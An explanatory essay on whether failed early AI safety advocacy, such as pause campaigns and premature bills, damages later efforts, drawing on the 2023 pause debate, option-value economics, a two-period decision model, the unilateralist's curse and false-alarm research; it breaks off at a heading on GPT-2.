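# The reputational and option costs of failed early AI safety interventions

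## The claim that a failed early attempt can do lasting harm

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing large-scale harm. Some of its work is political, including drafting bills, lobbying legislators, publishing warnings and pressing AI companies for pledges. Much of this work starts before anyone knows exactly what to ask for. An advocate with a half-ready proposal can put it forward now and learn from what happens, or hold it back, study the problem and return later with something better. Other areas of policy present the same choice, but many people in AI safety think the harm could include human extinction and that only a few years remain to prevent it. They therefore see wasting a year or a chance to act as a serious loss.

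The argument for waiting has three premises:

1. An early attempt is more likely to fail than a later one.
2. A failed attempt lowers the chances of the attempts that follow it.
3. What its backers learn from the failure is worth less than the chances they lose.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should wait. Critics usually don't dispute the first. Some deny the second because they think defeats leave later chances unchanged or even improve them. Others grant that a defeat does damage but deny the third, because people who have fought and lost gain knowledge and contacts that study could not have given them. The difference matters because evidence of damage counts against only the first objection. If a senator stops meeting with a group after its bill fails, that is evidence of damage, but the group may still have learned enough to make up for it.

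An *early intervention* here means a bill, campaign, public warning or pledge that its backers put forward before they have the evidence, support or knowledge they expect to have later. Suppose a group persuades a state senator to introduce a licensing bill for AI developers before there is an agreed test for which systems are dangerous, and the group expects such a test within two years. The bill is early even if the technology is already advanced.

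*Reputational cost* is the loss of trust or standing that a failed attempt causes its backers or others associated with them. Suppose the licensing bill collapses when an engineer points out in committee that it would cover ordinary spreadsheet software. The committee chair loses trust in both the group behind the bill and a university centre that merely shares a funder with it, and stops returning their calls.

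*Option cost* is the value lost when an attempt removes later choices or makes them less likely to succeed. Suppose a better bill two years later would have had a 40% chance of passing, but has only a 25% chance after the failed attempt. The option cost is 15 percentage points multiplied by the value of the law. A group can incur this cost without harming its reputation, for instance when legislators pass a token version of its bill and consider the subject closed.

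### Failing, succeeding badly and being ignored

People who warn that advocacy will "backfire" may mean different things. An attempt fails when someone with the power to accept it considers it and refuses, as California's governor did in 2024 with the AI safety bill SB 1047. It succeeds badly when a government or company adopts it and the result is worse than no action. An attempt can also be largely ignored. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a march on the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, which is closer to being ignored than to being refused. An ignored attempt takes time and money but leaves few people with a grudge.

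The argument for waiting described above is about attempts that fail, but much of the writing cited in its support is about campaigns that succeed in getting a bad policy adopted. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), for example, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a pause on building larger AI models that rested on executive orders. Enforcement would be spotty, progress in hardware and algorithms would continue unaffected, and there would be a good chance that the next president from the other party would cancel the pause. Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that such a pause would be a bad thing.

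### From quiet expert work to the 2023 debate

For most of its history, the field avoided the problem by keeping its warnings from the public. Researchers dealt with executives and policymakers they could reach directly, and Transformer describes the exclusion of everyone else as deliberate. One motive was a fear that loud warnings would start the race they were meant to prevent. That fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the idea of extinction by AI to many readers but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, now one of the companies in the race.

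By 2023 the quiet approach had public critics. In March of that year an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months, and in September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate on whether to push for a pause. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. In *Debate series* (2023), West judged the letter unlikely to succeed but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a strategy. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects the main entries and many responses. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) observed that everyone taking part thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would make things better.

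In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023), listed in West's invitation under the AI research group EleutherAI, argued against a pause. She asked readers to judge the pause that existing governments would most likely enact rather than an ideal one. She expected it to bind some Western countries and leave out hardware. Safety researchers would then have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading system of the day, and would lose the feedback that stronger models provide. Less careful developers would move abroad or underground. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy sixteen times the performance after a decade. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could use the whole gain at once, and AI capabilities would jump faster than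 anyone could check them.

All of this happens after the advocates win. Belrose also thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, and told a critic that its supporters would either go ahead with too few countries or back down and have no pause. She described no particular harm from backing down. Her essay is therefore about harm from success, and it gives very little support to the second premise, that failure spoils later chances.

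The critic was David Manheim, another invited participant, who called the essay a straw man. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and commit to building an international system of rules, not a brief halt in a few countries. In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, he also made one of the debate's few direct points about failure, that failures differ in kind. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, did not stop war, yet Manheim credited it with "a huge change". He could think of few treaties or treaty negotiations that had backfired, though most fall short of what their supporters hoped. He acknowledged a stronger argument that Belrose had not made, that an existing treaty can prevent the world from getting a tougher one.

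Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, responded to the argument about reputational harm. People had told her many times that anything done under the banner of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field, and that clumsy newcomers would upset relationships in Washington. She granted that this could happen, but drew a different lesson from her earlier work in animal advocacy. In that movement, one organisation can run a hostile campaign against a meat company while another welcomes the same company's investment in meat substitutes, and in her experience the radicals made it easier for the "reasonable" people to get a meeting. She thought guilt by association had been a more serious danger when the movement was tiny and the idea of AI risk was strange. She feared partisanship most. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", she wrote, the phrase would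 be useless overnight. But she expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not safety advocates took part, and she expected a pause to become harder to win as people came to rely on the technology. This last claim bears on the first premise, which most critics don't challenge, because a later attempt is not obviously safer if conditions get worse with time.

Stephen Clare looked for a middle course in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023). He pointed to residents who block new housing, who rarely say they oppose building. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to local wildlife, and few people will argue against that. Survey figures in the replies to his post partly fit his point, with 70% saying AI should be regulated and 51% supporting a pause on AI research. Some readers wanted both kinds of group, because PauseAI could make strict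 regulation look moderate. One reader worried that the milder demand could lead to weak rules, which could persuade people that the danger had been dealt with and reduce support for anything stronger.

### A more direct case for harm

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post on LessWrong (a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read), comes closer to claiming that early advocacy damages later advocacy. It gives three reasons, and the main one concerns laws passed for the wrong purpose. Suppose advocates who fear extinction persuade legislators to act on something easier to explain, such as chatbots that help people make biological weapons. Companies spend money, solve that problem and carry on building more powerful systems. The advocates must then ask for a different law. Legislators would have to keep listening to them, accept that a second and larger danger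 exists, and forgive their advisers for having worried about it all along. The advocates would also have to win over everyone who backed the original rules for the stated reasons and now regards the matter as settled.

Another of the post's reasons is that governments told about a dangerous technology may want it for themselves. The third concerns expertise, and its example is an advocacy group's published page predicting that criminals would probably use AI to hack nearly everything and shut down the internet. The writer thought any security specialist consulted by an important reader would have dismissed both the page and its authors, and got the group to change it. This example does involve reputational cost in the strict sense, but the writer describes harm that was avoided and gives no example of harm that occurred.

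The post's proposed remedy is to tell officials openly about the extinction risk, and to do so first. This is an argument for a different early intervention, not for silence. Its writer later added notes saying that their views had changed and that the post no longer fully represented them.

Some replies disputed how the post weighed the downsides. One held that work on modest policies builds the contacts and experience needed for ambitious ones later. Another commenter thought even flawed regulation was worth having in case AI improves slowly. The original poster answered that if survival is hard in the actual world, hoping for a slower one is a way of flinching. The commenter replied that nobody knows which world is the actual one, and offered a rough calculation. If there is an 80% chance that AI will improve slowly enough for imperfect regulation to be useful, and such regulation works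 half the time in that case and never if AI improves very fast, it has a 40% chance of working overall. The commenter considered that much better than a strategy aimed at the worst case that works 5% of the time at any speed. On this view, people who disagree about early attempts may actually disagree about how much time is left for later ones.

The dispute continued after the debate. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replied that people ask for a pause because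 they think the milder proposals on offer are inadequate. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, attacked the concern with respectability itself. He wrote that most legislators have never heard the argument about extinction, so the field's problem is more their ignorance than their disbelief. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalled experts in Berkeley telling her that a pause was almost impossible, and cited the idea's progress over the following three years as evidence against them.

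### Why funders treat advocacy as the riskier grant

The same disagreement affects which groups get funded. A failed research grant usually just wastes the money, but a failed advocacy grant can also harm other organisations by making AI policy partisan or helping to entrench flawed rules. Some funders also worry that weak groups will crowd out stronger ones, because a congressional aide has very little time for AI and may give a weak group the meeting that a stronger one needed. Funders who reason this way will hold advocacy groups to a much higher standard than research teams.

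Advocates answer that the comparison leaves out the harm of neglecting advocacy. Good proposals do not reach legislators unaided, so a decade of excellent research is wasted if nobody takes it to Congress, and the loss is greater the sooner dangerous systems arrive. They also doubt that an aide's attention is fixed, since a good meeting can make someone more willing to take the next one. The discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* includes the stronger, unqualified claim that "bipartisan advocacy is harmless". Two participants in that discussion disagreed about the effects of a presidential executive order on AI, and neither offered a way to tell who was right. One thought that acting without Congress had made later laws harder to pass. The other thought the order had raised the profile of safety testing and made the regulation of AI training easier to propose.

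### The proposed mechanisms

Those who expect lasting harm describe several ways it could happen. People whose warnings appear to have been false may lose their audience. Hearing a weak argument early may make people more resistant to a strong one later, an effect psychologists call attitude inoculation. A proposal can provoke countermobilisation, in which opponents raise money and form alliances that outlast the fight. Radicals can make moderates look unreasonable by association. If an attempt succeeds, the fear is lock-in, where an adopted rule tends to persist because people, budgets and other rules have adapted to it. Public pressure may also push companies to favour safety work that looks good over work that is effective.

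On the other side, organisers speak of "losing forward", which means running a campaign so that even a defeat leaves their side with more people, skills, allies or public support. A failed demand may still widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. Radicals may also help moderates by making them look reasonable. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which extreme groups raise or lower support for moderate ones. And while safety advocates wait, AI companies and their lobbyists keep talking to legislators.

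## When trying early costs more than it teaches

Anyone considering an early attempt must judge, under uncertainty, whether the lessons of a failure would be worth the opportunities lost. Economists worked out much of the reasoning for this kind of decision in the 1970s, while studying choices about wild land and roads.

### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that an owner can develop now or later but can never restore. In a made-up example, building on a valley now earns 10 in the first decade. In the second decade the buildings are worth either 60 or minus 40, with equal probability, depending on how much damage they do. The average for the second decade is 10, so building now seems to be worth 20 and building later only 10. But an owner who waits will know which outcome is coming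 and will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth half of 60, or 30, which is more than building now.

Waiting seemed to be worth 10 but is worth 30. The difference of 20 is the *quasi-option value*, the extra value of keeping a choice open when better information will arrive before the decision. Because building is irreversible, doing it at once would make sense only if the first decade earned more than 20, which is the value of a 50% chance of avoiding a loss of 40.

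Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result using the example of a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will approve too many irreversible projects, even if they are not averse to risk.

Companies face the same choice when they invest, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard book on it in 1994. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their basic case as a factory that makes one widget in each period forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings in expected revenue worth 1,100, a profit of 100. A company that waits a year builds only if the price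 goes up, for a profit of 650. Since the odds of that are one in two and the profit comes a year later, waiting has an expected value today of about 295. The company should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Fisher showed that the environmental theory and the investment theory are formally the same. In both, the option to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. An AI safety group that shelves a bill for two years therefore gets no option value from the delay if it studies nothing, or if it does excellent research but legislators have lost interest by the time it finishes.

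Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, that people also misuse the idea. Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the worse choice, because the immediate gain from acting may outweigh it. Any comparison that allows for later learning also already includes quasi-option value. Someone who has counted the later chances that a failed bill would destroy would therefore count the same loss twice by also subtracting "option value".

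A failed campaign is easier to reverse than a road built through a forest. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay about strategy for the effective altruism movement, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and measures it by the direct cost of going back. By that measure, a group can easily reintroduce a bill but may struggle to win back a committee chair who no longer takes it seriously. First impressions of a group can also persist after its views change. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes how this happened to its publisher, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the same movement. In its early days, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, partly because the idea brought easy publicity. It later said several times that most people should not do this, but many people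 still think it is the organisation's main advice.

### When only trying gives the information

In the valley example, the owner gets the information whatever they do. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, people can find out what development does only by developing something, which strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. They thought such cases were less common than people suppose. For example, a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

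In AI policy, whether a test can identify dangerous systems is a question for research, and a failed bill adds very little to the answer. It is much harder to learn from research alone how strongly companies will fight a licensing rule or which clause will alarm a governor. Advocates who want to learn by doing and those who want to wait until they know more may both be right if they have different questions in mind.

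Even when we can learn only by acting, a small action may be enough. Freeman had assumed that any amount of development reveals everything, which makes it sensible to develop a little and look. Fisher and Hanemann replied that more development may bring more information, with diminishing returns, so that the best amount lies between a token effort and the whole project. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects whose funders can review the results after each stage and decide whether to stop. Because of that option, a first stage can be worth paying for even if the project as a whole looks like a loss.

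For an advocacy group, the first stage might be a draft that it shows privately to a few hostile lawyers, or a modest bill in one state. These take few resources and do little damage if they go badly. But opponents may not bother to fight a modest bill, so the group may not learn what it most needs to know, which is how legislators behave under heavy lobbying.

### A two-period model

Suppose a group can push for a law now or wait for one later opportunity. If it pushes now, it wins with probability p and gets a law worth v, which in this model is never replaced by a better one. If it loses, the later opportunity comes in time with probability s, and the group then has a chance f of winning a good law worth V. If it waits, the later opportunity is just as likely to come, and the group then has a chance w of winning the good law.

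Trying now is worth p·v + (1 − p)·s·f·V.

Waiting is worth s·w·V.

What the group learns from study while it waits goes into w. What it learns from losing goes into f, along with any damage the loss does to its standing. If distrust costs the group 20 percentage points and experience wins back 10, a w of 50% becomes an f of 40%. Trying early pays when

f > (w − p·v/(s·V)) / (1 − p).

In the three cases below, p is 20%, w is 50% and V is 100.

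| Case | s | v | Value of waiting | Trying early pays if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second chance is certain | 100% | 100 | 50 | 37.5% |
| A second chance is doubtful | 60% | 100 | 30 | about 21% |
| The early law is weak and blocks a better one | 100% | 40 | 50 | 52.5% |

When a second chance is certain and an early law would be as good as a later one, trying early is worthwhile as long as failure would reduce the group's later chances by no more than a quarter. The group with an f of 40% should narrowly prefer to try, since trying is worth 52 and waiting 50. This margin depends heavily on p, the early bill's chance of passing. If p is only 5%, f must be at least about 47% to justify trying, so a bill that unlikely to pass is worth attempting only if failure would barely reduce the group's later chances.

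When a second chance is doubtful, because a policy window may close or dangerous systems may arrive first, trying early can be worth a much greater risk to later attempts, since the group might never get to make them. With these numbers, if s is below 40%, trying early is the better choice even if failure ruins every later attempt. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* acknowledges that option value may not matter much to a movement that will be short-lived or whose best opportunities are fleeting. The usual argument for caution, as given in *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, is that the action is irreversible, whereas a group that holds back now can still act later. This assumes that s is close to 100%, which people who expect dangerous AI within a few years have reason to reject.

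The threshold for the weak early law is 52.5%, which is higher than w, so the attempt is worth making only if failure would improve the group's later chances. Even winning would leave the group worse off, because it would get a law worth 40 and give up a prospect worth 50. Belrose worried about this kind of harm from success in the pause debate. Whenever v is less than s·w·V, an early win is worth less than waiting, and protecting the group's reputation can't make the attempt worthwhile. But a weak law can be worth fighting for if the better one may never get a vote. With s at 60%, waiting is worth only 30, which is less than the weak law's 40, and the threshold drops to about 46%.

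### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI legislation, and the cases show only which matter most. The model is also too simple in ways that affect the answer.

Real groups can usually try more than twice, so f and w must be the chance of winning at least once in the remaining attempts. Two later attempts with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance of at least one win (if the results are independent), so a group that recovers quickly may do better than one that waits to make a single attempt with a 50% chance. This advantage disappears if each defeat makes the next more likely.

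The model also omits partial wins. A bill may lose its main clause in committee but pass with a useful reporting rule, or fail in one state and pass in a neighbouring one. Some of these outcomes leave room for a stronger law later, but in the model every early win is final.

The most serious omission is that early and later failures can share a cause. Suppose half of all legislatures are receptive and half are hostile. In a receptive legislature, an early bill has a 40% chance of passing and a later bill has an 80% chance. In a hostile one, the chances are zero and 20%. Averaged over both kinds, p is 20% and w is 50%, as before. Suppose also that an early failure does not hurt later bills. A group that has just lost is more likely to be facing a hostile legislature, so its chance next time is 42.5%, not 50%. An observer who compares groups that lost with groups that waited will see a drop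 of 7.5 points and may blame the failed bill, although the drop occurs only because the groups that lost were more likely to face hostile legislatures.

That mistake makes failure look more harmful than it is, but the same arithmetic also leaves less room for real harm. The break-even point is still 37.5%. If bad news about the legislature alone lowers f to 42.5%, real harm can lower it by only 5 more points before the early attempt stops being worthwhile, not the 12.5 points the table seems to allow.

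### Credibility that belongs to many groups

In the model, a group's failed attempt hurts only its own later chances, but failure can also damage other groups' reputations. For the group with an f of 40%, trying early is better than waiting by 2 points. Suppose its failure would also cut another group's chance of passing a different law, worth 100, from 50% to 45%. Failure has a probability of 80%, so the other group's expected loss is 4 points. Trying early would then leave the two groups 2 points worse off in total, even though the first group gains.

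Credibility is a shared resource. Whoever launches a campaign gets the publicity and the new donors, but if it fails, others share the loss of trust. 80,000 Hours describes a small-scale example in which an enthusiast who hasn't thought through the objections pitches a new cause to every millionaire who might be interested. The millionaires refuse, and are then less willing to meet anyone else with a similar idea.

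Its large example is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was earning to give. When the exchange collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2022, causes he had supported lost credibility too. This shows that reputations can be shared, but a fraud is far more damaging than a defeated bill, so the case provides little evidence of how much trust associated groups lose after an honest failure.

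80,000 Hours thinks policy on advanced AI "might be the very riskiest" field it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. 80,000 Hours and Elmore both expect reputational harm to matter less in a field that is already large and established. Both rely on experience and judgement, not measurement. 80,000 Hours also worries that its warnings will mostly influence cautious people, who need them least.

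### The unilateralist's curse

Groups that ignore other groups' losses will try too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this happens even when every group cares only about the common good. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When any one of several groups can launch a campaign, the most optimistic group in effect makes the decision.

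Suppose a campaign would do one unit of harm, and each group's estimate of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single group then has a 16% chance of mistaking the campaign for a good idea. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten. No group in this example is careless or selfish, and their estimates are correct on average.

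The risk grows with time, as it does with numbers. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* observes that a movement repeatedly tempted to take the same irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually, provided the chance of giving in each time never falls below some minimum above zero. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone ties the movement to a political party, the chance that it happens within twenty years is 64%.

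Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups can share their information before deciding, hold a vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution. Groups that follow a vote or an institution's decision can still keep their own opinions, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A group that cannot consult anyone can require a higher estimated value before it acts. In one version of their model, where the prior spread of values equals the typical estimation error, each of two groups should act only if it estimates the initiative's value at more than 0.54 units. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1. The paper's example of collective restraint is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which American microbiologists agreed to in 1974 and kept until the Asilomar conference settled on safety guidelines in February 1975.

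The curse also has an opposite, which advocates of caution rarely mention. If any one group can block an initiative, the most pessimistic group decides. Suppose four organisations will endorse a joint bill only if all of them agree. If the bill would do one unit of good, there is again about an even chance that at least one of them misjudges it and blocks it. Giving many groups a veto can therefore make a coalition too cautious, through the same errors of judgment that lead independent groups to act too readily.

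### When deference paralyses a field

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection to their own principle, that history seems full of people who did good by ignoring their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also concede that in a society with strong pressure to conform, the curse may have done good by counteracting that pressure.

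*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues from that concession. Anyone with an unpopular plan already has to overcome loyalty to friends, the loss of funding and promotion, and the difficulty of coming up with a better idea. A general rule of deference adds another obstacle. According to the post, people who want to stop a project should name the specific harm they expect.

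How far this applies to AI safety depends on how independently people in the field form their opinions. The arithmetic of the curse assumes that each group makes its own errors. If most people take their views from the same few researchers and funders, ten organisations may amount to two or three separate judgements, which weakens both the curse and the case for trusting the majority. The Berkeley experts whom Elmore recalled would presumably have voted against starting a campaign for a pause. A commenter under the LessWrong post suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", in which people form their own opinions but consult others before acting. This works for a group that expects an honest hearing, but less well for one whose main complaint is that the field's leaders have the wrong strategy.

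Institutions can also partly replace individual restraint. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of testing can catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, and names future AI as a case, though he is writing about people who release a technology, not people who propose to restrict one. Legislatures have later stages too, since committees can amend bills and governors can veto them. These stages protect the public from bad laws, but they don't protect the reputations of a bill's backers, who lose credibility when a hearing exposes its flaws.

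Both sides of this argument use the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who found in 1847 that handwashing saved patients' lives. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists him among people whose independence did a lot of good. 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning. By its account, infections fell sharply on his unit, but he communicated badly and fell out with his colleagues, who came to regard him as a crank and stopped washing their hands. Thousands more patients died before later researchers proved him right. We can't tell from his story how soon doctors would have taken up handwashing if he had waited until he could make a better case.

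## How warnings that seem false reduce trust

The two-period model takes the damage from a failed attempt as an input. When the failure is a warning that did not come true, probability theory can suggest how large the damage should be. An audience rarely knows whether a source is reliable, so it starts with an estimate. After each warning, it can revise that estimate using Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the outcome was if the source is reliable with how likely it was if the source is not.

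### What one failure should cost

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 70% chance that an expert is reliable. The expert predicts without hedging that AI will cause a disaster within the year, and no disaster happens. Suppose also that such predictions fail 20% of the time when they come from reliable experts and 60% of the time when they come from unreliable ones. At the start of the year, there was a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that the expert was reliable and would be wrong, and an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the expert was unreliable and would be wrong. The committee now knows that one of these happened, so its trust should fall to 14/32, or about 44%. A second failure would reduce it to 21%. If the next prediction came true instead, trust would recover only to 61%, and the expert would need another success to get back above 70%.

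Now suppose the expert had said there was a 10% chance of disaster. The committee worries that the expert may be an alarmist, who would say 10% when the true chance was 1%. A quiet year has a probability of 90% if the expert is right and 99% if the expert is an alarmist, so it lowers trust only from 70% to about 68%. It would take about a dozen quiet years, treated as independent, to lower trust as much as one failed flat prediction. If the disaster did happen, trust would rise to 96%.

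The same protection applies to alarmists, because the committee could listen to one for a decade before it had good reason to stop. Sceptics therefore have a point when they complain that such warnings are almost impossible to refute.

The small penalty also depends on the audience remembering the number. A committee that hears "10%" as "this will happen" will treat a year without the event as a failed prediction and cut its trust to 44%. Even when 10% is exactly right, the event doesn't happen nine times out of ten, so accurate experts will usually lose trust through this mistake.

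Something similar happened in the central United States in 1990. Iben Browning, a self-styled climatologist with a doctorate in biology, put the probability of a large earthquake in the New Madrid region between 1 and 5 December at 50%. According to Talk Business & Politics, he carefully called this a projection, but others soon treated it as a prediction. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, by Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, reproduces an advertisement for his videos, and even that gave the odds as a "50-50 chance". Reporters overwhelmed the small town of New Madrid, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) cited one count of more than 100 television trucks in the area. No earthquake came, and the Southeast Missourian later wrote that this was what people remembered.

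Browning deserved to lose more trust than someone who says 10%. If the true chance of an earthquake in those five days was close to zero, a quiet week should have reduced a listener's trust in him from 70% to about 54%. But *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* (Major and Atwood, 1997) found that some people rated the news coverage as less believable afterward, some rated it as more believable and others did not change their ratings.

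### What false alarms do to behaviour

Psychologists call this loss of credibility the false alarm effect, or the cry wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz reported a series of laboratory experiments on it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He started with a simple threat, then varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and people's opportunities to protect themselves. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore credibility. Breznitz found fairly strong and reliable effects, but volunteers in a laboratory have little to go on except the warnings.

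Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence comes from American tornadoes, because about three quarters of official tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different proportions of false alarms. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in that proportion raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter inferred these large effects from casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

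Two surveys measured behaviour more directly and reached different results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a severe weather event. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about this result, partly because most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's false alarm record did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But almost everyone in these surveys lived in a county with a very poor record, where on average nearly 90%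 of warnings had been false alarms, so the surveys provide little evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

Both surveys found that people do not accurately track how often false alarms happen. In most of the areas that Trainor and colleagues studied, more than half of the warnings were false alarms, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict these ratings after controlling for other factors, but trust in local forecasters did. People who already trust a source may not see an uneventful day after a warning as a failure. An AI safety group whose warning seems false may therefore lose little standing with its supporters, even though its opponents will cite the warning for years.

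LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether forecasters could reduce the problem by warning less often. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiment in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice, but its threshold for recommending salt differed between groups. The table gives averages for the 354 students in the analysis, leaving out a control group that received no advice. A compliance score of 1 means students made the recommended choice no more often than they would have without the advice.

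| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt | False alarms among its recommendations | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose slightly as false alarms became rarer, but students stopped following the advice when the aid warned too rarely, perhaps because it missed many freezing nights. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on any outcome. Telling students the probability of freezing, however, improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice, even though the aid was wrong just as often.

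This supports giving a probability with a warning, but a low probability can make people less likely to act. In other versions of the task, students who saw a probability of around 20% salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was still the better choice. An expert who says "10%" may therefore keep more trust after a year in which nothing happens, but persuade fewer people to act on the danger.

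Lost trust may also affect behaviour less than it seems to. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports an experiment that created a difference in trust in science among more than 1,400 people but did not change what they intended to do about their health. Failing to warn of a disaster can damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano, which observers later judged justified although no major eruption followed, with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari, which drew lasting criticism. People in AI safety who keep quiet to protect their credibility risk losing trust this way.

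None of these audiences closely resembles a legislature listening to AI experts. Someone in tornado country hears many warnings and learns within hours whether each was right, while a legislator may hear only a handful of warnings about AI in a career, with no agreed date by which to judge them. The experiments make it plausible that false alarms reduce trust, but we cannot use them to estimate how much one failed AI warning would reduce it.

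### A low bar for attention

Even a source that has lost some trust may deserve a hearing. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they treat many patients as possible heart attack cases to miss very few. Price also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

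For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, the loss of trust calculated above makes almost no practical difference. If the committee's trust in the expert who says 10% falls from 70% to 44%, its estimate of the chance of disaster should fall from about 7% to about 5%, which is still far above one in 10 million. These estimates assume that the chance is 10% if the expert is reliable and 1% if not.

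With such a low bar, anyone could demand attention by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but it means a low bar helps people only while their audience still regards them as experts. The argument also applies only to attention, so a legislator can accept that a 5% risk of catastrophe needs urgent study and still vote against a particular bill.

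### GPT-2 and the forecasts with dates

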